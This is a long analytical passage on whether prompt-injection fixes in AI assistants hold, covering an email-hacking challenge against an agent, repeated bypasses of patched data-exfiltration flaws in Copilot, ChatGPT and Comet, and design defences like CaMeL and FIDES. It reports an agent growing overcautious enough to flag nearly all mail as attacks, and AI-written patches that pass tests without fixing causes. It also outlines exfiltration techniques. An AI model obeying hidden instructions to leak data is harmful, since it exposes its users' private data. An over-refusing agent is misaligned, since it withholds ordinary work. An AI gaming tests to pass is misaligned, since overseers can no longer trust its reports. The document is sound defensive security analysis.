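Many attacks succeeded in Gray Swan's and Microsoft's contests, but none did in Irarrázaval's challenge. His assistant, Fiu, ran on OpenClaw, software for personal AI agents, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. Its protection was a prompt of about 15 lines. As he explains in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026), the prompt told Fiu never to reveal a file of secrets, and never to change its own files, run code or send data elsewhere because of an email.

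The challenge's website, HackMyClaw (2026), said contestants could use any language, encoding or deception, but only by email. The first to extract the secrets would win. The prize started at $100 and reached $1,000 on 26 February 2026, after sponsors contributed. Fiu had instructions not to reply to email without its owner's approval.

The 0.05% upper bound that the rule of three gives for the attack success rate is valid only if the 6,000 failures were independent trials, and several facts about the challenge undermine that figure.

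Fiu read emails in batches and kept notes between them, so one attack could affect how it handled the next. After about 500 emails, it wrote in its notes that the traffic was probably a coordinated security exercise. It also began to skip messages that looked like attacks, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. If only the first 500 emails reached an assistant that was not yet expecting attacks, the bound rises to 0.6%, which is 12 times higher. Even that bound is generous, because a crude attack makes a subtle one in the same batch easier to recognise.

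The emails were also not independent because some came from the same sender, including 20 variations that one person sent in four minutes. Counting each of the roughly 2,000 senders as one trial would give an upper bound of 0.15% on the chance that the next such sender succeeds. Most senders made one-shot attempts without feedback, so this bound is weak evidence about attackers who can test and revise.

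The challenge also didn't measure whether Fiu was still useful. When someone congratulated it on reaching the top of Hacker News, a technology forum, it replied that the compliment might be an attempt to build rapport before asking for secrets. A reader of the public log noticed that Fiu had begun to label almost all incoming mail as an attack, which would make it hard to use for ordinary email.

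Finally, Irarrázaval tested only one scenario. In Gray Swan's contest, Opus 4.5 resisted every attack in 24 of the 37 scenarios, with an average of about 320 attempts on each. Anyone who had tested just one of those 24 would have reported a clean result for a model that contestants broke in 13 others. Irarrázaval tested a different model, Opus 4.6, with far more attempts (6,000), but neither difference makes one scenario representative of the rest. In the forum discussion *HackMyClaw* (hentrep, 2026), one commenter reported a successful injection against OpenClaw with the same model, using a set-up that passed emails to the model in the channel meant for the user's own messages.

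Simon Willison, who writes often about prompt injection, found Irarrázaval's result surprising and took it as a sign that developers' efforts to train models against injections are working. But he still wouldn't deploy a system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts can't rule out a more sophisticated attack. His caution is justified because the challenge mostly tested casual, one-off emails.

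Irarrázaval had conceded much of this in February. He agreed with commenters that the batches affected the exercise and that hundreds of suspicious emails put the assistant on alert. A fresh assistant for each email would have been a better test, but he thought it would cost too much. He defended the rule against replying as realistic, since most people would set up OpenClaw to ask for approval. That fairly describes the victim's assistant, but an attacker could install OpenClaw, copy the published instructions and practise with full feedback before sending any email. In his own account, Irarrázaval says that a patient attacker who exchanges 20 emails with the assistant is more dangerous than one who sends 20 variations at once. He would also have liked to test weaker models, which would have shown whether these attackers could break anything.

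### How to read an unclaimed prize

If nobody breaks the fix in a contest, that is stronger evidence when people had a good reason to try hard. Suppose a skilled attacker values their time at $50 an hour and thinks they have a 5% chance of winning a $1,000 prize. Their expected winnings are $50, which justifies one hour of work. If the same bypass would be worth $100,000 to a criminal because it works on every customer, the same odds and hourly rate justify 100 hours. Some people will work much longer than the prize justifies, for fun or for their reputation, but the company can't assume that the most skilled attackers will.

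Gray Swan's prize pool came to about $86 per contestant, and Irarrázaval's final prize came to about 50 cents per sender. Most of the emails to Fiu arrived before the prize reached $1,000. The challenge had drawn 4,000 emails by 20 February, when the prize was at most $500.

A small prize also gives successful attackers a reason to keep quiet. *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), a mailing-list reply to Schneier, pointed out that someone who finds a weakness may earn far more by waiting until the product ships. If finders might keep quiet, a contest with no reported bypass can be much weaker evidence that the fix works. Suppose there is an 80% chance that someone in the contest would find a bypass if the fix were weak, and no chance if it were good. If the finder would certainly report it, a clean result cuts the odds that the fix is weak by a factor of five. If the finder would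 keep quiet half the time, the factor is only 1.7.

Organisers can partly prevent this by running every attempt on their own platform. Gray Swan's contestants submitted only about 68,000 of their 272,000 attempts for judging, but the platform recorded the rest too. Practice on a private copy leaves no such record, so the effort to first success looks smaller than it was when a team submits one attack after what may be hundreds of failures.

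A longer contest gives people time to develop better attacks. In Gray Swan's contest, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Against several models, attacks began to succeed more often somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because contestants were reusing strategies that worked. A contest that ended after 4,000 attempts per model could have missed those strategies.

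Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024) set an end date of 20 January 2025 but allowed an extension if too many levels had too few successful teams. According to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025), the contest ran into February. Such a rule is cautious because it gives attackers more time when the defences seem to be working.

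However, keeping a contest open longer adds little evidence if people lose interest. Fiu received 4,000 emails in its first three days and only about 2,000 after that. The company should report how many people made a sustained effort and for how long, as well as how many weeks the contest was open.

A developer running a contest can enter the old version of its assistant alongside the new one, under random names and with the same prize for breaking either. The developer can then check whether the prize and the duration were enough for people to break a system known to be weak.

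## Patched products that were later bypassed

Commercial products stay open to attack for years, unlike contests, which end on a set date. Since 2024, security researchers have repeatedly extracted data from an AI assistant, waited for its maker to release a fix, and then found another way to extract it. Their reports show how these fixes have fared against attackers the maker did not choose.

Most of these researchers work for companies that sell security products. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), for example, announced the latest flaws in Microsoft's assistant on the website of Cato Networks, which sells AI security and red-teaming. Such companies have much more reason to publish dramatic successes than failures. The basic facts are still usually reliable, because the product's maker has confirmed the flaw by fixing it, and often by giving it a number in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

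### Microsoft 365 Copilot from 2024 to early 2026

Microsoft 365 Copilot can search a company's emails, documents and chats to answer employees' questions. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an early leak that a researcher found in February 2024. A phishing email made Copilot look up sensitive information in the user's inbox and hide it in a link as invisible characters. The data left the company only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

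Aim Security discovered EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot that attackers could exploit without a click from the user. When Copilot read an attacker's email, it gathered other data and encoded it in a request that the attacker could observe. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the patch in May. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, writes that Microsoft had several attack chains from Aim from the start. Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers and rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

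Microsoft then added a feature to Copilot that displayed web code as a page inside the chat. Loading an image from an outside address can carry data out in the address, so Microsoft removed images from these previews. But Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, an independent researcher's account, explains that style sheets can also load outside resources, including fonts. The browser had a list of permitted addresses, but the list differed between versions of Copilot and was looser for fonts than for images. The researcher reported the leak on 16 October 2025, and Microsoft completed the fix 140 days later, on 5 March 2026. Microsoft had also fixed a similar leak through images in Bing Chat, which he reported in 2023.

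### SearchLeak and CoSnitch

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 2026) described an attack that began with a link to a genuine Microsoft page. Text in the link became a request to Copilot's enterprise search, which looked through the victim's mailbox and wrote an image address containing what it found. Microsoft converted web code in Copilot's answers to plain text, but only after Copilot had finished writing, and by then the browser had already requested the image. The browser's list of permitted addresses should have stopped the request, but it included Bing. Bing has a feature that fetches an image from any address it receives, so it passed the data on. Superhuman had a similar flaw, since its list included a Google address that could store data for an attacker.

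Varonis had used the same first step in Reprompt, an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version. According to Windows Central (2026), Reprompt was reported in August 2025 and patched on 13 January 2026. Varonis was surprised that the technique also worked in the enterprise version, which was supposed to have extra safeguards.

Microsoft had patched SearchLeak by mid-June, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool*. The attack needed all three weaknesses (the link, the late conversion and the Bing feature), so Microsoft could have stopped it by fixing any one and leaving the other two open.

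Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) covers another one-click leak in Copilot Personal. The researchers asked Copilot why a link could not run a request automatically, and turned each refusal into a follow-up question. Copilot eventually named an undocumented setting and described the protections that had disabled it. The setting worked when the researchers tried it, so if Copilot's account was accurate, those protections had already failed.

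Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, a month before Microsoft patched Reprompt, so the dates don't support calling CoSnitch a bypass of the Reprompt fix. Microsoft already knew about CoSnitch when it patched Reprompt, and patched CoSnitch seven months later, on 18 August 2026. In *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, TechRadar could only speculate about how Microsoft had fixed it. Without knowing how the fix works, outsiders can't tell whether it blocks the whole attack route or only the version Varonis reported.

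### Copilot in Word: two fixes in 144 days

The clearest case of a fix that was too narrow comes from Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist. He hid instructions in a Word document as small white text on a white background. When somebody used the document as a source for a new report, Copilot halved the report's financial figures and copied the hidden instructions into it. The report could then infect other documents in the same way, even after the original was gone.

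iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* gives the dates. Måløy informed Microsoft on 6 March 2026. In early April, Microsoft released a new version of the editing feature, and his original text stopped working, but a reworded one got through. On 14 July, Microsoft moved Copilot in Word to a newer model, GPT-5.5. By the next day, Måløy had a modified attack working again. Antipov (2026), in *Минус половина бюджета за клик. Встречайте новый метод автоматического взома через Copilot*, adds that the attack also worked with GPT-5.6.

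Måløy published his findings on 28 July, after 144 days. *AI Worming through Word* (jmason.ie, 2026) quotes him crediting Microsoft with blocking each text he had submitted. However, he says that rewording the text "changes the payload, but not the underlying vulnerability". Microsoft could have replayed his original document a thousand times after the April fix without seeing a successful attack.

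Måløy argues that the flaw is hard to fix because a model has to read untrusted text to judge it, and by then the text has already influenced the output. A separate filter would need to be about as capable as the model it protects. This is a good argument against relying on the model or a filter, but it doesn't apply to ordinary code. Copilot removed the formatting before the model read the document, which made the hidden text look like the rest. Code that removed invisible text at that stage would at least force an attacker to write the instructions where people could see them.

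Måløy had reported two other sets of Copilot flaws earlier in the year, and Microsoft addressed both, according to CyberInsider. One set let a web page plant a false memory in Copilot, and its fix reached every customer automatically. The other let outside emails manipulate Copilot in Outlook, for example by changing meeting times in a daily summary. The fix for the Outlook flaws works only if the customer has switched on a label for external senders, so Copilot can remain vulnerable at companies that haven't.

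### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026, the team that had found EchoLeak, by then part of Cato Networks, published three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Each starts with an email that the victim never has to open. The next time the victim asks Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieves the email and follows its instructions. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes three ways for the data to leave:

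- Copilot writes an image address containing the data, and Bing fetches it. Microsoft fixed this on 15 November.
- Copilot creates a document with the data inside a link, and Microsoft's own servers open the link while processing the file. Microsoft fixed this on 11 November.
- Copilot runs code that sends the data straight to the attacker. Microsoft fixed this on 17 September.

Cato had reported all three between 29 July and 20 August. It knew of no attacks on customers.

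Antipov (2026) points out in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that the first attack uses much the same exit as SearchLeak. The attack starts from an email, though, instead of a link. Cato reported it at most about 11 weeks after Microsoft patched SearchLeak. Microsoft may have closed one of SearchLeak's other two weaknesses in June and left the Bing exit open. Varonis had publicly described that exit and advised companies to check their lists of permitted sites for any that fetch addresses on request.

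The second attack left almost no signs for the victim to notice. In Cato's tests, the attack sent the data out one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, whether or not anyone opened the document.

The third broke the guarantee in Microsoft's documentation that no network traffic enters or leaves the sandbox, the isolated environment where Copilot runs code. Rubrik Zero Labs separately describes an escape from Copilot's code sandbox that reached the underlying machine and then the victim's Microsoft 365 data. These two cases show that software restrictions need testing too.

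Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak, and said that Microsoft's protection against injections had not blocked any of the three attacks. That is a fair criticism of the protection, but it doesn't mean the EchoLeak patch failed, because Copilot had since gained new abilities and each one created another way for data to leak. A test in May 2025 could not have covered features that Microsoft had not yet released, which is why deVadoss limits any claim about a failure rate to a frozen configuration.

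Cato also used AI agents, which earlier researchers mostly lacked, to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and revise their next attempts. A fix that would have stopped a few people working by hand in 2025 may not stop the same people using agents.

### ChatGPT, Comet and Grok

ShadowLeak was an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which can read a user's Gmail and browse the web. A hidden instruction in an email made the agent find private data and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers could have missed it. The security company Radware reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

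OpenAI's fix stopped ChatGPT from adding data to a URL and let it open only URLs exactly as they appeared in the text. Radware's next attack, ZombieAgent, got around this by supplying a ready-made URL for each character. ChatGPT could then leak data without changing any URL, because its choice of which ones to open, and in what order, spelled out the data. Radware reported ZombieAgent in late September, and OpenAI fixed it in December.

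OpenAI later introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people who handle very sensitive information. It limits connections to outside services and disables features such as live browsing. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported on 6 November 2026 that Check Point Research had found a way around it. ChatGPT could display web code as a page, inside a sandbox that prompted the user before contacting anything outside it. It also blocked direct attempts to open new windows. But the sandbox's permissions still allowed pop-ups, and a page nested inside the first page could open one that the sandbox's rules did not restrict. OpenAI has since added safeguards that stop this attack.

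On 25 July 2025, Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported that Perplexity's browser Comet would follow instructions hidden in a web page it was summarising. Perplexity released a fix on 27 July, and Brave found it incomplete the next day. Brave tested again on 13 August, and the flaw appeared to be gone. After Brave published its findings on 20 August, further tests showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully fixed the problem, despite the clean result on 13 August.

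An attack on an AI assistant counts here only if it got around an earlier fix. *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, 2026) describes a technique that keeps malicious instructions encrypted until they are inside a trusted environment. A filter that inspects the text on arrival would receive only the encrypted version, much as Clive Robinson's argument from cryptography predicts. This is a serious weakness in general safeguards, but it isn't evidence that a fix for a particular injection failed.

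### Same flaw, new route or different flaw

Attacks that follow a patch fall into three groups: those that exploit the same flaw because the fix covered too little, those that reach the same outcome by a new route, and those that exploit a different flaw in the same product. An attack can belong to different groups depending on which earlier fix we compare it with. SearchLeak reused Reprompt's flaw in another version of Copilot, but it was a new route to the same outcome as EchoLeak.

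Each gap in the table runs from the fix to the date researchers reported the later attack, or to the publication date if the report date is unknown.

| Earlier fix | Date of fix | Later attack | Gap | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, clickable link | July 2024 | EchoLeak | About 6 months | New route |
| EchoLeak | May 2025 | Fonts in page previews | About 5 months | New route |
| EchoLeak | May 2025 | ReLeak | About 15 months | New route |
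| Reprompt | January 2026 | SearchLeak | At most 5 months | Same flaw, other version |
| SearchLeak | June 2026 | ReLeak, through Bing | At most 11 weeks | New route, same exit |
| Copilot in Word, first fix | April 2026 | Reworded text | Under 4 months | Same flaw |
| Copilot in Word, second fix | July 2026 | Reworded text | 1 day | Same flaw |
| ShadowLeak | August 2025 | ZombieAgent | About 7 weeks | New route |
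| Comet, first fix | July 2025 | Brave's retest | 1 day | Same flaw |
| Lockdown Mode | – | Pop-up windows | – | New route |

CoSnitch is missing because Varonis reported it before the Reprompt fix. Måløy's Outlook attack belongs to the third group because changing meeting times is a different harm from leaking data.

The time between a patch and its bypass doesn't show how long the fix really held. Måløy needed a day because he had an attack ready to modify and was waiting for the new version. ReLeak took much longer to appear, but part of it depended on features that didn't exist when Microsoft patched EchoLeak. A fix can also be weak from the start without anyone finding out for a year.

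The return of the same flaw contradicts the strategy claim, which is that the attack strategy no longer works in any wording. The message claim can still be true, as it was for Copilot in Word. For Comet, even that claim is doubtful, because Brave repeated its tests the next day and found the first fix incomplete.

Both of those claims can still hold after someone finds a new route. EchoLeak's original email may never have worked again, and the exit it used may have stayed closed. ReLeak contradicts the broader impossibility claim that no email can make Copilot send data out. It also contradicts any budget claim whose stated budget covers a small professional team with AI agents. Microsoft's promise of a sandbox without network traffic was also an impossibility claim, and the third ReLeak attack disproved it. OpenAI claimed less for Lockdown Mode, which was meant to reduce the risk. The pop-up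 attack contradicts only the stronger assumption that nothing in a preview could get out of the sandbox.

A different flaw contradicts none of the five claims about the original vulnerability. It contradicts only a claim that the whole product is safe.

None of these cases can test the rate claim, because the reports don't say how many attempts failed before one worked.

### Variants of patched flaws in ordinary software

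Incomplete fixes are also common outside AI. Google's Project Zero research team tracks flaws that attackers exploit before the maker knows about them. In June 2022, team member Maddie Stone counted 18 such flaws so far that year. At least nine were variants of already patched flaws, and four of those were variants of flaws that attackers had exploited in 2021. Stone concluded that more thorough patches and tests could have prevented at least half of the 18.

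Stone started from exploited flaws and looked back for a related patch, so the result does not mean that half of all patches fail. Measuring the failure rate would require starting from patches and tracking what happened afterward. If software makers had released 10,000 patches, for example, and nine had led to an exploited variant, the share that failed in this way would be 0.09%, even though those nine variants would still make up half of the exploited flaws.

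Engineers can often find the faulty code in ordinary software and remove the cause, but nobody can point to the part of a language model that makes it follow an injected instruction. Much of what went wrong in the Copilot and ChatGPT cases, however, was in ordinary software. SearchLeak relied on a text conversion that ran too late and a Bing feature that fetched any address, both of which Varonis calls classic bugs. Makers can fix such bugs completely, and each fix removes a way for data to leak, even if the model still follows injected instructions.

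AI models now write many security patches. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password management company 1Password tested how well models do this. They asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious, recently disclosed flaws in open-source software without seeing the official patches. One of the flaws, in Google's Gemini command-line tool, let a prompt injection run code. Some runs allowed a single try, some let the model revise its patch after feedback from a checking program, and others let it explore freely. The researchers also varied how accurate and complete the instructions were.

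A patch counted as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing anything else. Both models had low success rates. They often closed only some of the vulnerable code paths, or added a check that passed the tests without removing the cause. The researchers had expected more than 30% of patches to leave the flaw open or create a new one, and they describe the results as worse than that.

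These results don't give a failure rate for patches in general, because Mierczuk and colleagues deliberately chose complex flaws, and both developers have since released stronger models. The two models also did most of the grading, and people reviewed the cases where they disagreed. However, the way the patches failed is relevant to prompt injection, because a patch that passes the supplied test but leaves other paths open is like a fix that blocks only Måløy's first document. The risk is greatest when an AI model writes the fix and can see the test, because it can keep revising until that test passes.

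### Why the cases give no failure rate

The table includes only fixes that were later bypassed, so it is not evidence that most fixes fail. Rewterz's *Critical Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Expose Data* (2026) reports that Microsoft disclosed three other information leak flaws in Copilot on 7 May 2026, all of them already fixed. If those fixes have held, probably nobody will write a report about it.

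The error could also go the other way. Some fixes may be weak without anyone having tried to break them, and a criminal who breaks one has every reason to keep quiet. Let *F* be the number of fixes, *b* the share that a capable attacker could bypass, and *d* the chance that somebody finds and publishes a bypass when one exists. The expected number of fixes with a published bypass is

*F* × *b* × *d*.

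Ten bypassed fixes could come from 20 fixes of which half are weak, if researchers find every weakness. They could also come from 1,000 fixes of which 10% are weak, if researchers find one weakness in ten. We know only the product of the three numbers, so we can't calculate *b* from the cases.

Existing public records don't supply the missing numbers. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26129* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes one of the three May flaws in a single sentence. It names the product but no version, and omits how Microsoft fixed the flaw or tested the fix. *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), the CoSnitch entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, has an AI-generated summary that lists both Copilot Personal and 365 Copilot as affected, while Varonis describes a flaw in Copilot Personal. Anyone who used that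 entry to count failed fixes could assign the case to the wrong product.

The cases are still useful for setting a starting belief about new fixes, because they show that large, well-funded makers have released fixes that somebody bypassed within days or weeks. A customer who hears that a prompt injection flaw is "fixed" therefore has good reason to ask exactly what the maker is claiming.

### A register of fixes

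Estimating a failure rate would require a register of all fixes, including those that nobody has bypassed. Vendors would need to enter each fix when they release it, before anyone knows whether it will work. Medical researchers register trials in advance for the same reason, since trials with disappointing results otherwise tend to go unreported.

Each entry would need at least the following:

| Entry | Reason |
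|---|---|
| Date of the fix and version of the product | A later model or feature can undo the fix or add a new route |
| Which of the five claims the maker is making | A reworded attack contradicts some claims and not others |
| What the fix assumes | Testers can attack the assumption directly |
| Whether customers have to switch it on | Some customers may not be protected |
| Every retest, with its date, hours of work and result | Failed attacks count as evidence too |
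| Every bypass, with its date and group | A returning flaw and a new route have different causes |

The register would not need to publish working attacks. Måløy withheld his exact wording, but readers can still tell from his account what the fixes failed to cover.

Makers would also have to record changes they don't announce. When the researcher behind Embrace The Red retried an attack on the consumer version of Copilot, it no longer worked, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce it either. He thinks Microsoft had most likely added filters and other safeguards in the meantime. Without a record of what changed and when, nobody can tell whether such a flaw is gone or only harder to trigger.

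Listing every fix would supply *F*, but researchers would still choose which ones to attack, and they would probably prefer famous products and fixes that look weak. An independent laboratory could correct for this by retesting a random sample. Suppose the register lists 400 fixes, and the laboratory samples 60 of them a year after release. It gives each to a team that knows how the fix works and has 40 hours to bypass it. If the teams bypass nine, the estimated failure rate against such teams is 15%, with an upper confidence bound of 25%.

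The register could also show how the share of fixes that have been bypassed grows over time. The Kaplan–Meier method can account for recent fixes, which have been tracked only briefly, as it does for contest teams that stop early. But this works only if the laboratory retests on a fixed schedule, because otherwise the date of a bypass mostly reflects when somebody chose to test.

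## Guarantees from system design

A maker can also assume that attackers will sometimes hijack the model, and rely on ordinary software to block harmful actions. The model then only proposes actions, and code outside it approves or refuses them. That code doesn't interpret the wording of an injection, so rewording it doesn't help an attacker get past the code.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

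Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal for a division between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose a user asks the email assistant to find Bob's address in their messages and send him the time of a meeting.

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan, as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
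2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the messages. The privileged model never sees them.
3. When the plan needs something from the messages, the interpreter passes them to a quarantined model, which has no tools. This model returns a value, in this case an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
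5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a set of rules and allows or refuses the call.

A hostile message can't add a step that forwards a file, because the model that wrote the plan never read the message. It can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the plan would then send the meeting time to the wrong person. A rule in step 5 can prevent this by blocking any recipient that came from untrusted text, but it also blocks Bob's real address if that came from an email.

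### Information-flow control and FIDES

CaMeL commits to a plan in advance, but many tasks require an agent to look at one result before choosing the next step. Microsoft's FIDES allows this. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to all data. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and the confidentiality label can list the permitted readers. When the agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read a file, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read an email, a summary of both may go only to

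{Ana, Ben, Chloe} ∩ {Ben, Chloe, Dev} = {Ben, Chloe}.

FIDES then applies two basic rules. It allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it and all its details come from trusted data. It allows information to be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read it. Developers can relax the first rule for particular details, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the message.

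FIDES stores an untrusted email in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. If the planner read the email directly, all its later decisions would count as untrusted, and the first rule would block most of them. The planner can pass the variable to a tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about its contents. The software can restrict the answer to yes or no, for example when the planner asks whether any message requests a meeting. A developer may decide to trust such an answer, because an attacker can control only one bit.

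In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. Hiding untrusted data in variables reduced this to 21, and enforcing the rules reduced it to zero. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) has since announced, in May, that FIDES is available to developers. A second Microsoft post, *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents*, describes prototypes that include GitHub Copilot's command-line tool.

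### What such a design guarantees

The guarantee for the email assistant would be that, whatever an email contains and whatever the model outputs, the assistant takes no action that the rules forbid. This is an impossibility claim, but it covers only the forbidden actions and depends on four assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The labels are correct | An employee saves a confidential file in a folder that the software treats as public |
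| The rules are complete | A rule covers emails but not calendar invitations to outside guests |
| There is no unmonitored channel | A preview loads an image from an outside address, and the address contains the data |
| The code is correct | The check misreads an unusually formatted address |

Unmonitored channels are a practical problem, as ReLeak showed with Copilot's supposedly isolated sandbox and the pop-up attack showed with ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, adds that CaMeL assumes the user's request is trustworthy. A user who pastes a stranger's text into the request would therefore expose the privileged model to it. The survey also warns that several permitted steps can be harmful in combination. For example, the assistant might be allowed to send a file to a colleague whose mailbox automatically forwards everything to a private account.

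Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that confidential data can't flow directly to a place where an outsider can read it. But an outsider may still infer something confidential from which actions the agent takes. If the assistant contacts a supplier only when a confidential budget has money left, the supplier can infer from any message that money is left. Their model also excludes timing and the length of network messages. A stronger property, noninterference, would rule out inferences from the agent's choices. They rejected it as too restrictive, because the agent could hardly use any tool with publicly visible effects after reading something confidential.

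### One rule for the email assistant

Suppose the company adopts the rule that nothing from a confidential file may go to an outside address. If the four assumptions hold, the stranger's email can't cause a leak from the file, whatever wording, language, or attack strategy it uses, even a strategy nobody has invented yet. For this outcome, the company no longer needs to estimate how many strategies its tests have missed.

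The rule has to cover the file's contents in any form, as well as the file itself. A check for exact text could miss a secret that has been encoded or paraphrased, and so could the output filter that withstood 15,000 attacks. Labels avoid this problem because anything the model writes after reading the file inherits the file's label.

An email could still cause other harms, such as making the assistant leave a bank's fraud warning out of the summary, report a false deadline, or, as Costa and colleagues mention, produce an empty summary. They suggest requiring trusted content as well, but then the assistant could not send anyone a summary of outside mail. The attacker may also have taken over a colleague's account, which would still count as a permitted recipient. And a false summary might persuade the user to send the file themselves.

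### Fixed rules and a hijacked model

Some designs just list the tools an agent may use, without tracking labels. Such a list is easy to write but crude. In Shayoni and colleagues' network benchmark, banning the most dangerous tool blocked every legitimate change, yet agents still took other unsafe actions in 5% of attack trials.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, November 2026) compares four monitors, programs that approve or refuse each tool call. It first counts how many of 33 harmful variants of tool calls each monitor would let through. It then tests two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 13 tasks, with 156 attack trials for each combination of model and defence.

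| Monitor | Harmful variants allowed | Attacks that succeeded, 1.5B model | Attacks that succeeded, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66% | 86% |
| List of allowed tools | 27 of 33 | 42% | 67% |
| Simple checks on the details of each call | 18 of 33 | 10% | 21% |
| Stricter checks on the details | 6 of 33 | 9% | 22% |
| Permissions limited to the task, plus a confidentiality rule | 1 of 33 | 1.3% | 7.7% |

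With the strictest monitor in place, the models still proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of trials, so the protection came almost entirely from the code. All 14 successful attacks put a false statement in a report that the agent was allowed to write. If the trials were spread evenly across the 13 tasks, each task had 12, and the 7B model's 12 successful attacks mean that the attack worked every time on the report task. The 7.7% would then be one task in 13, and a test with a larger share of report-writing tasks would have given a higher rate. A list of the harmful outcomes that the rules still permit is more useful to a customer than this average.

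The strictest monitor's result is partly due to the test's design, because its permissions exactly matched the scoring program's definition of an authorised action. A real company has to write those permissions itself and may miss some. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated missing rules with an attacker in complete control of the model. When each rule had a 20% chance of being absent, average harm on a ten-point scale rose from 0.69 to 1.62. With a 40% chance, it rose to 3.21.

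### How the question of trial counts changes

Aljumaily and colleagues say the security question becomes "is the policy right, is the code right". An ordinary program gives the same answer to the same input every time, so running one case 299 times provides no more evidence than running it once. The number of tests needed depends on how many different cases the code could be given.

Suppose the email assistant's check depends only on the file's label, the type of recipient and the route by which data leaves. With three labels, four types of recipient and six routes, there are 3 × 4 × 6 = 72 cases, and one test of each is enough to check the logic. Finding out whether there is a seventh route is much harder, because none of those tests can reveal one. Engineers have to search the product's code and features for every way that data can leave.

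Sending more injections to the model is also a poor way to find faults in the check. In the table above, the simple and stricter checks did about equally well against attacks on real models, although the simple checks allowed three times as many harmful variants. The injections in those trials didn't vary the details of the calls enough to expose the difference. Testers should therefore send tool calls straight to the check, as an attacker in full control of the model could. Fuzzing can generate millions of calls with unusual addresses and file names. Böhme's estimate of residual risk applies directly to code like the check.

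Engineers can rule out some faults by proof instead of sampling. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT translates a CaMeL plan into a finite set of states. A program called a model checker then examines every path through them before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns that path, which the privileged model can use to repair the plan. CaMeLoT could fully express 22 of 28 CaMeL rules in this form. Most of the others depend on facts that are known only when the plan runs, such as who can read a shared file.

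The checker can also enforce rules about the order of events, such as requiring approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. In one experiment, it caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose the plans to go beyond what CaMeL's rules can express, so the result shows that the checker has a new ability but isn't a fair comparison of the two systems.

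In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) designed a small programming language for agents, proved a form of noninterference for every program in it, and checked the proof with the software Lean. In a program that makes no exceptions to its labels, changing the secret data can't change the probability of anything an outsider observes, except through whether the program finishes. The proof covers the interpreter that calls the model. Developers still have to label the data correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool.

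### Published weaknesses and the designers' replies

Garby and colleagues also found two leaks in CaMeL's code. In the first, a variable starts as "true" and becomes "false" only if, for example, an account balance is low. When the balance is high, the step that changes the variable never runs, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret. A later step can reveal that the balance is high by sending an email only if the variable is still "true". The privileged model is unlikely to write such a program while it reads only the user's request, but a guarantee should hold for any program.

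The second leak comes from retries. When a plan fails, software outside the interpreter prompts the privileged model for another. Whether a rule blocked the previous plan can depend on a secret, so each retry can reveal one bit, and enough retries can reveal the whole secret. CaMeL censors the error messages to try to limit this leak.

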